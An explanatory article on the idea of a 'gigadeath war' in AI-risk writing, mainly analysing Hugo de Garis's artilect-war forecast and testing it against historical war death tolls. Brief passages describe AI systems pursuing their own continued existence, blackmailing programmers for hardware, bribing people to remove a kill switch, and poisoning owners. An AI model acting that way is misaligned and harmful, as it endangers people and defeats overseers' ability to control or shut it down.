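# Gigadeath war: conflict that kills billions in writing on AI risk

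## What is a gigadeath war, and how does it differ from extinction?

A gigadeath war is a war that kills at least a billion people (the prefix *giga-* means a billion). In writing on artificial intelligence, the term is associated mainly with Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who led projects to build artificial brains at Utah State University and later at Xiamen University in China. De Garis expects a world war late this century over whether humanity should build machines vastly more intelligent than people. Later writers on AI risk mostly don't use his term, but many of them also describe wars that could kill that many people.

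Extinction, the death of every human being, is a much larger event than a gigadeath war. A war that killed a billion people today would leave more than seven billion alive. People often discuss the two together, especially when the subject is nuclear weapons or AI, but the risk of each has to be argued separately.

De Garis uses the word "gigadeath" in more than one way. The 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War* defines it as the "characteristic number of deaths in any major late 21st century war", whatever the war is about. In the Vice interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he uses it as a name for the whole scenario. The essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* uses it as an adjective and sees "no way out of a gigadeath artilect war". (An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a superintelligent machine.) He also tends to write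 of "billions" of deaths, so his forecast starts at about two billion, while the word's literal minimum is one billion.

Other writers have also used the word. Kaikki.org's *"gigadeath" meaning in English* (2025), an extract from Wiktionary, labels it "science fiction" and gives an example from the novelist Ken MacLeod, one of whose characters is relieved that "there will be no gigadeaths".

### The scale of deaths

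De Garis estimates that the Second World War killed 50 to 100 million people, and that about 300 million died for political reasons in the entire 20th century. A gigadeath war that killed one billion people would therefore have ten to twenty times the death toll of the Second World War, and more than three times that of the century's political deaths. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, call a risk catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths. One billion deaths is a hundred times that threshold.

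The top of the scale is the whole human population, which the United Nations projects will be 8.30 billion on July 1, 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. A billion deaths would be about 12% of humanity on either count.

| Deaths | What the number marks | Share of 8.30 billion people |
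|---|---|---|
| 1 million | One megadeath | 0.01% |
| 10 million | A common threshold for a global catastrophe | 0.1% |
| 50–100 million | The Second World War, on de Garis's figures | 0.6–1.2% |
| 1 billion | One gigadeath | 12% |
| 8.22 billion | A war that kills 99% of people | 99% |
| 8.30 billion | Extinction | 100% |

The shares are of today's population. The world had far fewer people in 1945, so the row for the Second World War understates the proportion that war killed. The UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), so the shares would overstate the proportion killed in a war late in this century. At that peak, a billion deaths would be just under 10% of humanity.

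Any death toll this large also depends on which deaths are counted. Bombs kill some people at once, and others die later of fallout, hunger, or the loss of hospitals and power. The natural reading of "a war that kills a billion people" includes the later deaths if they would not have happened without the war.

### Where "megadeath" came from

A gigadeath is a billion deaths. The word is based on the older "megadeath", meaning a million deaths, which English speakers use mostly as a unit for nuclear war. CRP-2B, an American civil-defence simulation of the 1970s, modelled the detonation of 1,444 nuclear weapons and estimated 85 to 125 million American deaths, out of a population of about 218 million. That is 85 to 125 megadeaths, which is around half the country and about a tenth of a gigadeath.

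The usual story is that Herman Kahn coined the word. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* argued that a country could fight a nuclear war and recover from it. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* repeats the story, saying that Kahn "invented a new metric" for his calculations.

There are reasons to doubt that Kahn coined *megadeath*. His book counts deaths in millions but never uses the word, and Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to 1953, seven years before the book came out. In a 1982 interview, Kahn said, "I know of no analyst who uses the term megadeath," adding that "the peace people" used it and supposed that the analysts did. He didn't explicitly deny coining the word, and he could have said it aloud years before he published, but the remark would be odd coming from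 its inventor. It remains unclear who coined it.

Some evidence supports his point about "the peace people". In November 1963 The New York Review of Books published "The Megadeath Intellectuals", a hostile piece on nuclear strategists by Marcus Raskin, a critic of US defence policy. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, released a few months later, a general whose lines echo Kahn's book holds a folder titled "Global Targets in Megadeaths". The film probably did more than anything Kahn wrote to associate the word with him.

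By the late 1950s many people believed that a nuclear war would end mankind, as it does in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Kahn answered that "disasters come in very different sizes", a line the Hoover Institution quotes in its summary of his book. He meant that the toll of a nuclear war depends on how the two sides use their weapons and protect their people. Even readers who find his optimism about recovery distasteful can accept that ten million deaths, a billion deaths and the death of everyone are separate outcomes.

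### Global catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A *global catastrophe* is an event that does serious damage worldwide, with ten million deaths as a common threshold. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Omnicide* is the killing of all human beings, whether or not anyone intends it.

Writers use "existential" in two senses. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the narrow one, in which an existential risk is only a risk of human extinction. In the wider sense, an *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, meaning everything that people now living and their descendants could still do or become. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about war, since a war might leave survivors who never recover.

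Three cases show how the terms come apart.

A war that killed one billion people would have a hundred times the death toll needed to count as a global catastrophe, but it would not be extinction. Nor would it be an existential catastrophe in itself, because 7.3 billion people would survive and the death toll alone would not prevent them from rebuilding. It could still lead to one, for example if the survivors fought a worse war or the victor imposed a regime that nobody could ever remove. This makes the war a *risk factor*, a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one.

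A war that killed 99% of people would leave around 83 million survivors, about as many as live in Germany today. This would not be extinction, and whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what happened over the following centuries. If the survivors rebuilt something like the present world, humanity would have kept its future despite 8.2 billion deaths. It would have lost that future if they dwindled or never advanced beyond scattered farming villages.

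In the last case, a government takes control of the whole world without a war or any deaths, and it has the means to stay in power forever and crush every attempt at change. Because no one dies, this is not a catastrophe by the ten-million threshold, nor is it existential by Sotala and Yampolskiy's narrow definition. It is an existential catastrophe in the wider sense if the tyranny is permanent and closes off most of what people could have done. Both conditions are demanding, and even a dictatorship that lasted two hundred years before falling would not meet the first.

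Gigadeath refers to a number of deaths, while existential catastrophe concerns the future, so the second is not simply a larger version of the first. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from being born. Jonathan Schell, a journalist who wrote on nuclear war in 1982, called this further loss "the second death". A war that kills a billion people, or even eight billion, does not cause it as long as enough of the rest survive and have children.

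### Terms for the machines

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast it with narrow AI, which reaches human level only in particular fields such as chess. An AGI would also handle fields that are new to it.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. De Garis's artilect is an extreme version, with mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level". The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how AGIs could suddenly become far more numerous or more intelligent if a breakthrough let them run on much less hardware, if they designed ever faster hardware, or if they became good enough at programming to improve their own software.

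*Alignment* is the difficult task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to have. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply. A powerful AI that is indifferent to human survival could be deadly even if it hated no one, because more resources and its own continued existence would help it achieve almost any goal.

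A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. This concept connects AI to war between states. If an AGI might give the group that controls it "overwhelming military, economic, or political power", as Sotala and Yampolskiy write, then a government has reason to want it first and to fear a rival who is ahead.

### Terms for the ways people die

That fear could start a war in two ways. A state might start a *preventive war* because it expects the enemy to be stronger later, even though it could have peace this year. Or it might launch a *pre-emptive strike* because it believes the enemy will attack within days or hours whatever it does.

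De Garis's scenario includes a preventive war. Opponents of the machines, whom he calls Terrans, attack the builders, or Cosmists, in what he labels a "first strike". The Cosmists are not attacking at that moment, but the Terrans act because the machines, which he calls artilects, would be too powerful to defeat once built. If the Cosmists saw the Terran forces assembling and fired first, that would be a pre-emptive strike.

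Both sides in that war are human. De Garis told Vice that he rejects "the Terminator scenario", in which people fight machines, because he thinks people will take alarm before the machines get really smart. Much of the work on AI risk has a different focus. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that people could use AGI to develop weapons or plan a political takeover, but set that possibility aside to concentrate on systems that do harm even though their owners mean well.

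Writing on AI risk usually classes harm as *misuse* if a person or state intends it and uses AI to bring it about, and as *accident* if it comes from an AI system and nobody who built or used the system intended it. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from how AI changes the incentives of many actors, with no single culprit or fault. For example, two governments might each cut short their safety tests because the other might otherwise get ahead. A gigadeath war could involve all three at once, and they may be hard to tell apart afterward.

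### How likely, how many, and whether anyone survives

Discussions of an AI war tend to conflate three questions: how likely the war is, how many people it would kill, and whether anyone would survive it. Each needs a different kind of evidence. Estimates of likelihood draw on politics, such as who fears whom and what stops them from fighting. Estimates of the death toll draw on the weapons, past wars, and the number of people within the weapons' reach. Survival depends on slower developments, such as whether food still grows somewhere and whether the people left can keep a society going.

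The answers also combine by multiplication, which is easy to forget:

chance of extinction through such a war = chance of the war × chance that nobody survives it, if it happens

Suppose a gigadeath war has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1% chance of leaving no survivors. The chance of extinction from such a war is then 0.1%. If the war would kill a billion people, a 10% chance of it means 100 million expected deaths, which equals the upper estimate for the Second World War. Someone could therefore think extinction through war is very unlikely and still rank a gigadeath war among the worst dangers of the century.

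De Garis argues separately for the first two answers, although his phrase "gigadeath artilect war" combines them. He expects the war because of the quarrel over artilects. He expects billions of deaths because he extends the rising tolls of past wars into the late 21st century, an argument that would apply equally well to a war over territory or religion. On the third question, he says nothing about the war itself. His paper mentions extinction only as something the artilects might do to humanity if the Cosmists build them, and his Terrans are willing to start the war to prevent it.

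## How did Hugo de Garis argue that a dispute over AI would kill billions?

De Garis worked on the idea for about twenty years, and in that time he changed his account of the war but barely changed the dispute behind it.

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) already asked whether humans or machines should be the dominant species. He compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where splitting the uranium atom might lead. In one respect an artilect worried him more than a bomb, since a bomb is "totally stupid" and people decide when to use it. He described two camps, the Cosmists, who would build artilects, and the Terrans (then called "Terras"), who would stop them. He expected a bitter conflict between the two camps on a "planetary and military scale".

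The word "gigadeath" does not appear in that paper, and de Garis gave no death toll for the conflict. Billions of deaths come up only in the comparison with nuclear war. He also thought the conflict might be avoided by sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and live with the results. His one worry was that the artilects might come back.

In a book-length manuscript from 2001, de Garis had the war begin at what had previously been the way out of it, a Cosmist colony on an asteroid. The colony was secret and armed, and he predicted gigadeath. A short essay from February 2001, hosted on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, summarizes the same argument. His book *The Artilect War* followed in 2005. The 2008 conference paper drops the asteroid. Instead, the Terrans seize a world government in a coup and start a purge, and the Cosmists, who have been expecting it,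 strike back.

The 2008 paper also has a third camp, the *Cyborgs*, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. De Garis had considered a third camp in 2001 but decided against it, mostly to keep the story simple, so in the manuscript the Cyborgs are a kind of Cosmist.

### The argument

Put in order, the steps are these:

1. People will be able to build artilects this century.
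2. Nobody can guarantee how an artilect will treat humans.
3. Some people will build artilects anyway.
4. Their opponents will think it right to kill millions of builders to save billions of people.
5. The opponents must attack before the artilects become too strong to beat.
6. The builders will see the attack coming and arm themselves.
7. With late 21st-century weapons, the fighting will kill billions.

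In the manuscript's first chapter, de Garis calls a major war over artilects "almost certain", which would require each of the seven steps above to be very likely. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all seven would be about 21%. For a 90% chance overall, each would need about 98.5%. He would reply that there are many routes to the war, and he does say that the details of how it breaks out don't matter much to him, but the routes he describes share these steps.

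De Garis uses hardware arithmetic to argue that machines could far outperform the human brain. He credits the brain with 100 billion neurons, each with about ten thousand connections that signal at most ten times a second, which makes 10¹⁶ bits per second. A hand-held object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits per second on his rounding, a trillion trillion times the brain's rate. He expected to see one bit per atom by about 2020, but commercial memory chips did not get near it. The missed forecast probably does little to weaken his argument, because a machine that could out-plan and out-invent people by a factor of ten would be frightening enough. De Garis accepts that speed alone is not intelligence, and expects neuroscience to supply the rest.

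De Garis based his claim that nobody can guarantee an artilect's attitude on his own work. He made neural circuits by "evolutionary engineering", which meant generating many variants of a circuit, scoring how well each performed, keeping the best, mutating them and repeating. The engineer ends up with a circuit that works but usually doesn't know why. De Garis thinks a brain is too complex to build in any other way, so its makers will know how it has behaved but little about what it will do next. Testing it in the factory would not solve this problem, because a machine of human intelligence might be dangerous during the test. In the 1989 paper, he also expected artilects to keep experimenting on themselves, so a moral code that worked at the start might later mutate away.

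This is probably the soundest step of the seven. Most current AI systems come from a different method, in which training gradually adjusts a network to improve its score, but their developers also choose the score without designing what forms inside the network. It follows that the risk is not zero, but not that it is high, and de Garis grants in one of his replies to readers that the chance of extermination "may be remote".

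De Garis argues that awe, money and military rivalry would drive people to build artilects. He illustrates the awe with a parable in which a visitor with godlike powers arrives on Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There will be no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. If that is a tragedy, he argues, then so is humanity refusing to build artilects. He also expects the United States and China to be rivals for decades, each afraid that the other will field smarter soldier robots, and he thinks both governments would respond to public opposition with more secrecy. A defence ministry in that position would build artilects whether or not it shared the awe.

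### From a ban to an asteroid

Chapter 6 of the manuscript describes the scenario de Garis finds most plausible, though he warns that the later parts are speculation. Household robots improve every year until their owners start to ask how intelligent the makers will let them get. Hate groups sabotage the robot companies and assassinate some of their leaders. Most people tolerate the machines as long as the machines hurt nobody.

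Then something goes badly wrong, though de Garis doesn't claim to know what. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, soldier robots might get out of control, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for better hardware. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries hold out. He suggests Japan, because so much of its wealth might depend on the industry. But more accidents turn these countries' citizens against the research, and in the end probably every country adopts Terran policies.

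Governments now hunt for secret research. Cosmists lose their jobs, and fanatics murder a few of them. The Cosmist leaders, some of them very rich, form a secret society and send several hundred people to an asteroid under cover of a mining company. Perhaps the miners pose as a religious order, which would explain why they never come home. Recruiters slip candidates truth drugs to learn their real opinions. On the asteroid, the colonists work on artilects and on a weapon better than anything on Earth. When the Terrans discover the colony, they threaten to vaporize it. The colonists then reveal the weapon, and the two sides enter a balance of terror like that between the United States and the Soviet Union.

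De Garis doesn't explain here how the war would start. He writes, "Imagine now that a war does break out," and goes straight on to how it might end. The Cosmists might win, after vaporizing billions of people, starving them in a nuclear winter or killing them with a plague of molecular robots. They might then return to exterminate the survivors, or ignore Earth and work on their artilects. Or the Terrans might win after terrible losses, and a few decades later another secret society would try again. He expects this to happen several times, "until eventually the Cosmists win."

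### The price of striking first

The Terran case for killing starts from self-defence. De Garis compares the Terrans with a man who shoots a burglar to save his family, and with a government that kills a dictator's soldiers now to avoid a larger war later. If the Cosmists could not fight back and five million people died, the deaths would be 0.06% of a population of 8.30 billion. A Terran who only counted lives would then favour the killing if he put the chance of extermination by artilects above 0.06% and was sure that the killing would remove the danger.

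But de Garis also expects the Cosmists to fight back, and he expects billions of deaths when they do. The Terrans can read this as well as anyone, and it changes their sum. Let *N* be the population, *D* the number of people the war kills, and *s* the chance that the war stops the artilects. Let *p* be the chance that artilects would kill everyone if the Cosmists built them. Without a war, the expected deaths are *pN*. With one, they are *D* plus the risk of losing the war and then facing the artilects anyway, which is (1 − *s*) × *p* × (*N* − *D*). The war is the less deadly choice only when

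*p* > *D* ÷ (*sN* + (1 − *s*)*D*)

De Garis gives the Terrans at least an even chance of beating the Cosmists, so this calculation uses 0.5 for *s*. *p* then has to be above about 22% if the war kills one billion of 8.30 billion people, and above about 39% if it kills two billion. A Terran who thought the danger remote would have no reason to start such a war.

One reply is that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so someone who gives them weight would accept a war at a much lower *p*. Another is that frightened people don't decide by calculation. The Terrans in the manuscript will accept only zero risk, and they intend to stop the Cosmists whatever the consequences.

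Both replies have some force, but a war on this scale is itself a danger to later generations. De Garis writes that humanity, to avoid extermination by artilects, "kills itself off (or almost)". If the war killed everyone, the Terrans would have caused the extinction they fought to prevent. He does think that humanity is more likely to survive a human war than an attack by artilects, because artilects would be so much better at extermination. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what the Terrans would gain. He also forecasts that the Cosmists win in the end, so a Terran who believed all of this would be sacrificing billions of lives only to delay that outcome. Some might accept that, but it's harder to see why they would feel that they had no choice.

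### Could a few hundred exiles threaten the Earth?

By the time the colony exists, every government opposes it. De Garis answers that the Cosmists will include some of the richest and most brilliant people alive, and he cites Los Alamos and the Normandy landings as large operations that were kept secret. But governments kept those secrets, using wartime budgets and police powers, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

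A better answer, also in the manuscript, is that the colony doesn't have to match anyone, because a weapon that copies itself would let a small group threaten a very large one. De Garis has in mind molecular robots that reproduce and eat all the plants, or that destroy human brains. This could work in principle, but only if such weapons are possible, a few hundred people can develop them in secret, and billions of people on Earth have found no defence. He expected molecular robot technology to be well developed by about 2020 to 2030, but nothing like his plant-eating machines exists.

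De Garis also undercuts this point himself. Near the end of the manuscript, he thinks it unlikely that the Cosmists could escape, build their artilects and leave everyone else in peace, because the Terrans have billions of brains to draw on and would eventually build a missile fast enough to catch them. Yet in chapter 6, a few hundred colonists have a weapon better than any on Earth. If the Terrans really are more inventive, the likely outcome is one destroyed asteroid and several hundred deaths.

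De Garis's account of the two camps' sizes has a similar problem. He considers a future in which the Terrans crush the Cosmists early, at the cost of a few million lives, but rejects it because both sides will become aware of the problem in roughly equal numbers and have time to prepare. In chapter 6, though, most people and every state side with the Terrans. Two equal camps could fight an enormous war, but a conflict between a united world and a hidden minority looks more like a police operation, perhaps a very brutal one. In the 2008 paper, de Garis gives the Cosmists "their own weapons and military" without explaining how they keep an army under a world government.

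The obvious way to arm the Cosmists properly is to give them a state. If one great power refused the ban, they would have a nuclear arsenal from the start and would not need an asteroid. De Garis's own reasoning supports this version, since he argues at length that military research will be the last to stop, if anything can stop it. But he rules it out by having every country side with the Terrans. Later writers on AI have worried much more about rival states than about exiles.

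### From hatred to war

Most bitter disputes don't end in war, so de Garis needs to explain why this one would. He offers a "gut feeling" that when two sides hate each other enough to kill, and both have the latest weapons, the conflict will be major. This addresses how large a war might be once it starts, but does little to explain why it would start.

De Garis's favourite comparison doesn't support his prediction of a war that kills billions. He likens the question of artilects to the question that divided the 20th century, "Who should own capital?" That dispute led to purges and to wars that killed millions, but the two nuclear superpowers never fought each other directly. If artilects divide the world in the same way, the natural forecast is a long and frightening standoff. Fear of extinction also doesn't usually make people violent. People who feared that nuclear weapons would end mankind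 have marched, lobbied and gone to prison, but they have very rarely killed weapons designers.

He has a stronger reply in the 2008 paper, which is that the Terrans face a deadline. A nuclear standoff can last for decades because neither side expects to become helpless by waiting. The Terrans have only a "time window", as de Garis calls it, which closes once the artilects exist. This is a real difference from the Cold War, and it is the best reason he gives for expecting violence. (Whether states actually start wars for this kind of reason is a separate question.)

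Still, a deadline is also a reason for governments to try every measure short of war, such as inspecting laboratories, controlling the equipment or imprisoning a few hundred researchers. In the manuscript, de Garis doubts that a ban would hold, because someone might one day build an artilect in a basement. But a few pages later, when his argument depends on the colony, he thinks it unlikely that isolated individuals could get the equipment, which would make a ban much easier to enforce.

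His hopes for world government further complicate his argument. The manuscript's glossary defines "Globa" as a future global state with its own courts and armed force, which he expects to rid the planet of major wars. By 2008 he thought such a government was likely to exist by mid-century, and in his scenario the Terrans capture it to begin the killing. He may be right that a world state would be worth seizing in a coup, but it could equally enforce the ban, and he doesn't explain why a coup is more likely.

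### If the machines improve too fast

One reader sent de Garis an objection that he says made him think harder than any other. The reader argued that if artificial brains improve exponentially, people will find out whether the machines are hostile before the Cosmists and Terrans have finished arguing. De Garis accepted this. He calls the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and their explosive growth the "climbing time", and he concedes that if it is shorter than about five years, there will be no artilect war between the two groups. There might instead be a war between humans and artilects, which he thinks humans would have no chance of winning.

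In defence, he argues that the brain is extremely complicated. He expects neuroscientists to work it out piece by piece and engineers to build each piece into the latest machines, so machines would become more intelligent over at least ten years, and more likely decades. He thinks the public would need only five to ten years to react once household machines showed real intelligence. His argument assumes that engineers must understand the brain before they can match it. If they can reach human-level intelligence another way, the difficulty of neuroscience is a poor guide to how long they will take.

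Ten years also seems short for the story in chapter 6, which includes a series of accidents, a ban, an embargo on the countries that refuse it, a witch-hunt, the founding of a secret society, and a colony that works on artilects for "many years". The ban might provide some of the time needed by keeping machines on Earth below the dangerous level, but that would mean the ban was working, at least on Earth.

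A slow climb in machine intelligence could also weaken de Garis's case that war is coming, because he says people are "incredibly adaptable" and will get used to living with smart machines. He finds it plausible that artilects might rise gradually, do no harm and leave the planet, but he rejects that outcome because Terran leaders would not accept the risk of waiting for it. The war would therefore require a climb slow enough for people to organize armies but too fast for them to get used to the machines. Such a speed may exist, but he gives no evidence that it is the likely one.

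### The audience votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked his listeners to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. The vote usually split about 50/50, or 60/40 one way or the other. He had expected about 10% to be Cosmists, who favor building artilects. He concludes that such an even split will make the war more bitter.

These votes are weak evidence. He doesn't report how many people voted, or when or where. The voters had chosen to attend a talk on artilects and had just heard a man who wanted to build them explain how magnificent they would be, and raising a hand committed them to nothing. The votes do modestly support the claim that some people will want artilects even after hearing about the danger, though many people would guess otherwise, as he did.

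The votes are much weaker evidence of hatred. De Garis says that most of his listeners were, like him, "highly ambivalent". An audience that sees both sides might split evenly without anyone in it being willing to kill for their side. In the manuscript, de Garis also admits that he paints the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect", and that real opinions will probably spread smoothly between them. He expects most people to side with the Terrans once the danger feels real, in which case the votes don't predict the size of the camps either.

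De Garis was himself ambivalent. "So publicly I'm Terran," he writes, and then, "Privately I'm Cosmist." For about ten years he refused to choose, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to make a choice he would not make himself. He then decided that he was a Cosmist at heart. But he also wanted people to have the chance to stop the Cosmists, himself included. He mentions that the Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, so mass killing was not an abstraction to him. He kept building artificial brains, arguing that the machines of the next 30 to 40 years would be useful and that it was too early to give them up.

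One reader sent de Garis a passage from the *Crypt Newsletter* that called him a "technoquack" and noted that he was looking for a Hollywood agent. He did have something to sell, and he is open about it. He had helped found a small film company, Artilect Productions, because he thought a frightening film would reach more people than a book. This doesn't make his forecast false, but it gave him reasons to tell the most dramatic version.

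### The critics

Many of de Garis's early critics were readers who thought he had misjudged the machines. One wrote to him that humans have evolved past the apes without feeling any urge to exterminate them, but every species of great ape is now endangered, mostly because of people who wish them no harm. Another suggested putting a bomb inside each machine. De Garis replied that a clever artilect might bribe someone to remove it, for example with a cure for cancer. These exchanges bear on the war only indirectly, because the Terrans go to war out of fear, and they could fear a machine that is harmless.

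A more damaging criticism is that the two camps may never separate. A listener at the University of Melbourne suggested to de Garis that people and artilects might gradually merge until it no longer mattered much who had a human body. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly expects people to merge with their technology, which would leave no clear sides to fight a war. He and de Garis argued in a BBC programme, "Human V2.0", and de Garis calls Kurzweil the optimist and himself the pessimist. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, took the Cyborg side by having surgeons put electronic devices in his arm. Warwick shared the fear that machines would overtake people, and thought that people should upgrade themselves to keep up.

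De Garis calls the merger idea naive. He argues that merging would prevent the war only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, and that some people will clearly refuse. Those who refuse will find the others alien. He imagines a mother who adds computing matter the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. Nearly all of the child's thinking is then artilect thinking, so in his view she has in effect killed her baby. Terrans would also become more paranoid because they could not tell such people from ordinary humans at a distance.

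De Garis is right that not everyone would convert, but peace requires only that no large, well-armed group wants to kill the people who do. Terrans are less likely to want that if many of them have a daughter or an old friend with an implant. Civil wars show that family ties don't guarantee peace, but they offer some protection, and he leaves them out of his argument.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a different kind of criticism in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), reading *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse. He compares the hopes of several robotics and AI writers with Jewish and Christian visions in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and people receive new and better bodies. The comparison is easy to make because de Garis calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion", speaks of artilects as gods and sees a "cosmic inevitability" in their rise. De Garis's version is in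 one way bleaker than the older ones, since the humans who bring about the new world may not live in it.

Geraci's reading does not refute de Garis's forecast, since a forecast can resemble an apocalypse and still come true. It does fit one odd feature of these texts. Between 2001 and 2008, de Garis replaced the colony, the ban and the balance of terror with a coup and a purge, but the death toll stayed at billions because he based it on past wars rather than on the events in his scenario.

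## Do the deaths in past wars support a forecast of billions?

De Garis takes his death toll from a small graph in the 2008 paper, which shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second World War and "Billions" for the artilect war. The last point is the forecast itself, so the evidence consists of three wars. He gives no equation or growth rate for extending the line.

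His 2001 essay on Writings by Ray Kurzweil instead extrapolates to "gigadeaths" from about 200 million deaths in the wars, purges and genocides of the whole 20th century. But that is a century's total, and political killing could reach two billion this century across dozens of conflicts without any one of them being a gigadeath war. The 2008 graph compares wars with wars, so it is the fairer one to test.

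### Extending the line

The simplest curve to try is exponential growth, in which the toll multiplies by the same factor every year. Suppose that the Napoleonic Wars had killed 1 million people by 1815, and that the Second World War killed 75 million, the middle of de Garis's range, around 1942. The toll then grew 75-fold in 127 years, doubling about every 20 years. Another 148 years of the same growth gives, for 2090,

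75 million × 75^(148/127) ≈ 11.5 billion deaths

That is above the UN's projected population peak of 10.3 billion, so this war would kill more people than there will be.

The result depends heavily on the oldest number. Modern estimates put deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million. If the true figure is 5 million, the toll doubled only every 33 years, and the forecast for 2090 drops to about 1.8 billion. Raising the Napoleonic toll by 4 million therefore lowers the forecast by nearly 10 billion, though 1.8 billion deaths would still make it a gigadeath war.

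The choice of wars matters even more. De Garis includes no wars between the Napoleonic Wars and 1914, so he leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people. On those figures, it killed at least as many people as he gives for the First World War, which began half a century later. Including older wars flattens the trend further. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) compiles 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Its middle estimate for the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths.

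Drawing the line to the Second World War from each of these starting points gives very different forecasts:

| Starting point | Deaths | Doubling time | Deaths in 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Lushan Rebellion, 755–763 | 13 million | 470 years | 93 million |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–1864 | 25 million | 54 years | 0.5 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, higher estimate | 5 million | 33 years | 1.8 billion |
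| Napoleonic Wars, de Garis's figure | 1 million | 20 years | 11.5 billion |
| First World War | 20 million | 14 years | 139 billion |

The An Lushan figure is very uncertain. It relies partly on tax censuses, whose totals may have fallen more because there were fewer tax collectors than because people had died. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth as large, but even that would raise the forecast only to about 125 million.

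### Why a graph of records rises

De Garis chose wars that were, or that he believed were, the largest of their time, and the death tolls in a list of record-setting wars can only rise. Even if war sizes had no trend, a longer history would tend to contain a larger maximum, just as the tallest person in a bigger crowd tends to be taller. Without a trend, new records should keep coming but at longer and longer intervals, and Cirillo and Taleb found that the records in their data fit this pattern.

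He also makes no allowance for population, though allowing for it doesn't lower the forecast. There were about 1 billion people in 1815 and 2.3 billion in 1942, so on his figures the share killed rose from 0.1% to about 3%. Extending that growth to 2090 gives a death toll of nearly twice the world's population. If the Napoleonic Wars killed 5 million people instead, the same method gives 29%, or about 3 billion people.

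Older wars weaken the trend further. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the Three Kingdoms wars in second- and third-century China killed 19% of humanity. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that Genghis Khan's conquests killed about 9.5% and the Second World War about 3%. By share of humanity killed, the record is therefore some 1,700 years old. However, Cirillo and Taleb warn that old wars look larger than they were because historians often group decades of separate fighting under one name.

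The period since 1945 also fits the curve badly. The version that starts from 1 million deaths passes one billion in 2018, yet no war since 1945 has killed a tenth as many people as the Second World War. De Garis could fairly answer that he was forecasting the size of a major war, and that none has happened recently. But then the last 80 years can't support his curve, which was his only evidence for the forecast.

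Clare's better argument is that a nuclear war might now kill about a tenth of humanity in hours, which took Genghis Khan's armies two decades. This makes a toll of a billion physically possible whatever the graph shows, but it doesn't establish an upward trend. The world had more than 64,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 10,000 today, so by that crude measure the capacity for killing has fallen.

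### Have large wars become rarer?

De Garis assumes that wars are getting worse. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries and that the decades since 1945 have been unusually free of war between the great powers. Historians call these decades the *long peace*. The usual explanations are nuclear deterrence, trade, the spread of democracy and international institutions.

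Statisticians have mostly asked whether the long peace could be luck. They start from the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who proposed that wars break out at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a fixed distribution in which a few wars are enormous. On this view, a quiet half-century needs no special explanation.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested Richardson's idea with modern methods and concluded that the likelihood of a large war between states had not changed in 200 years. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) explains the test in detail. The data cover 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, as a quarter of them did. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years,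 and five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated many histories, keeping the date each war began but drawing its size at random from the historical list. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the long peace, although the odds of a war being large never changed. About 11% contained a run of violence like that of 1914 to 1939. Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last until about the end of this century to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

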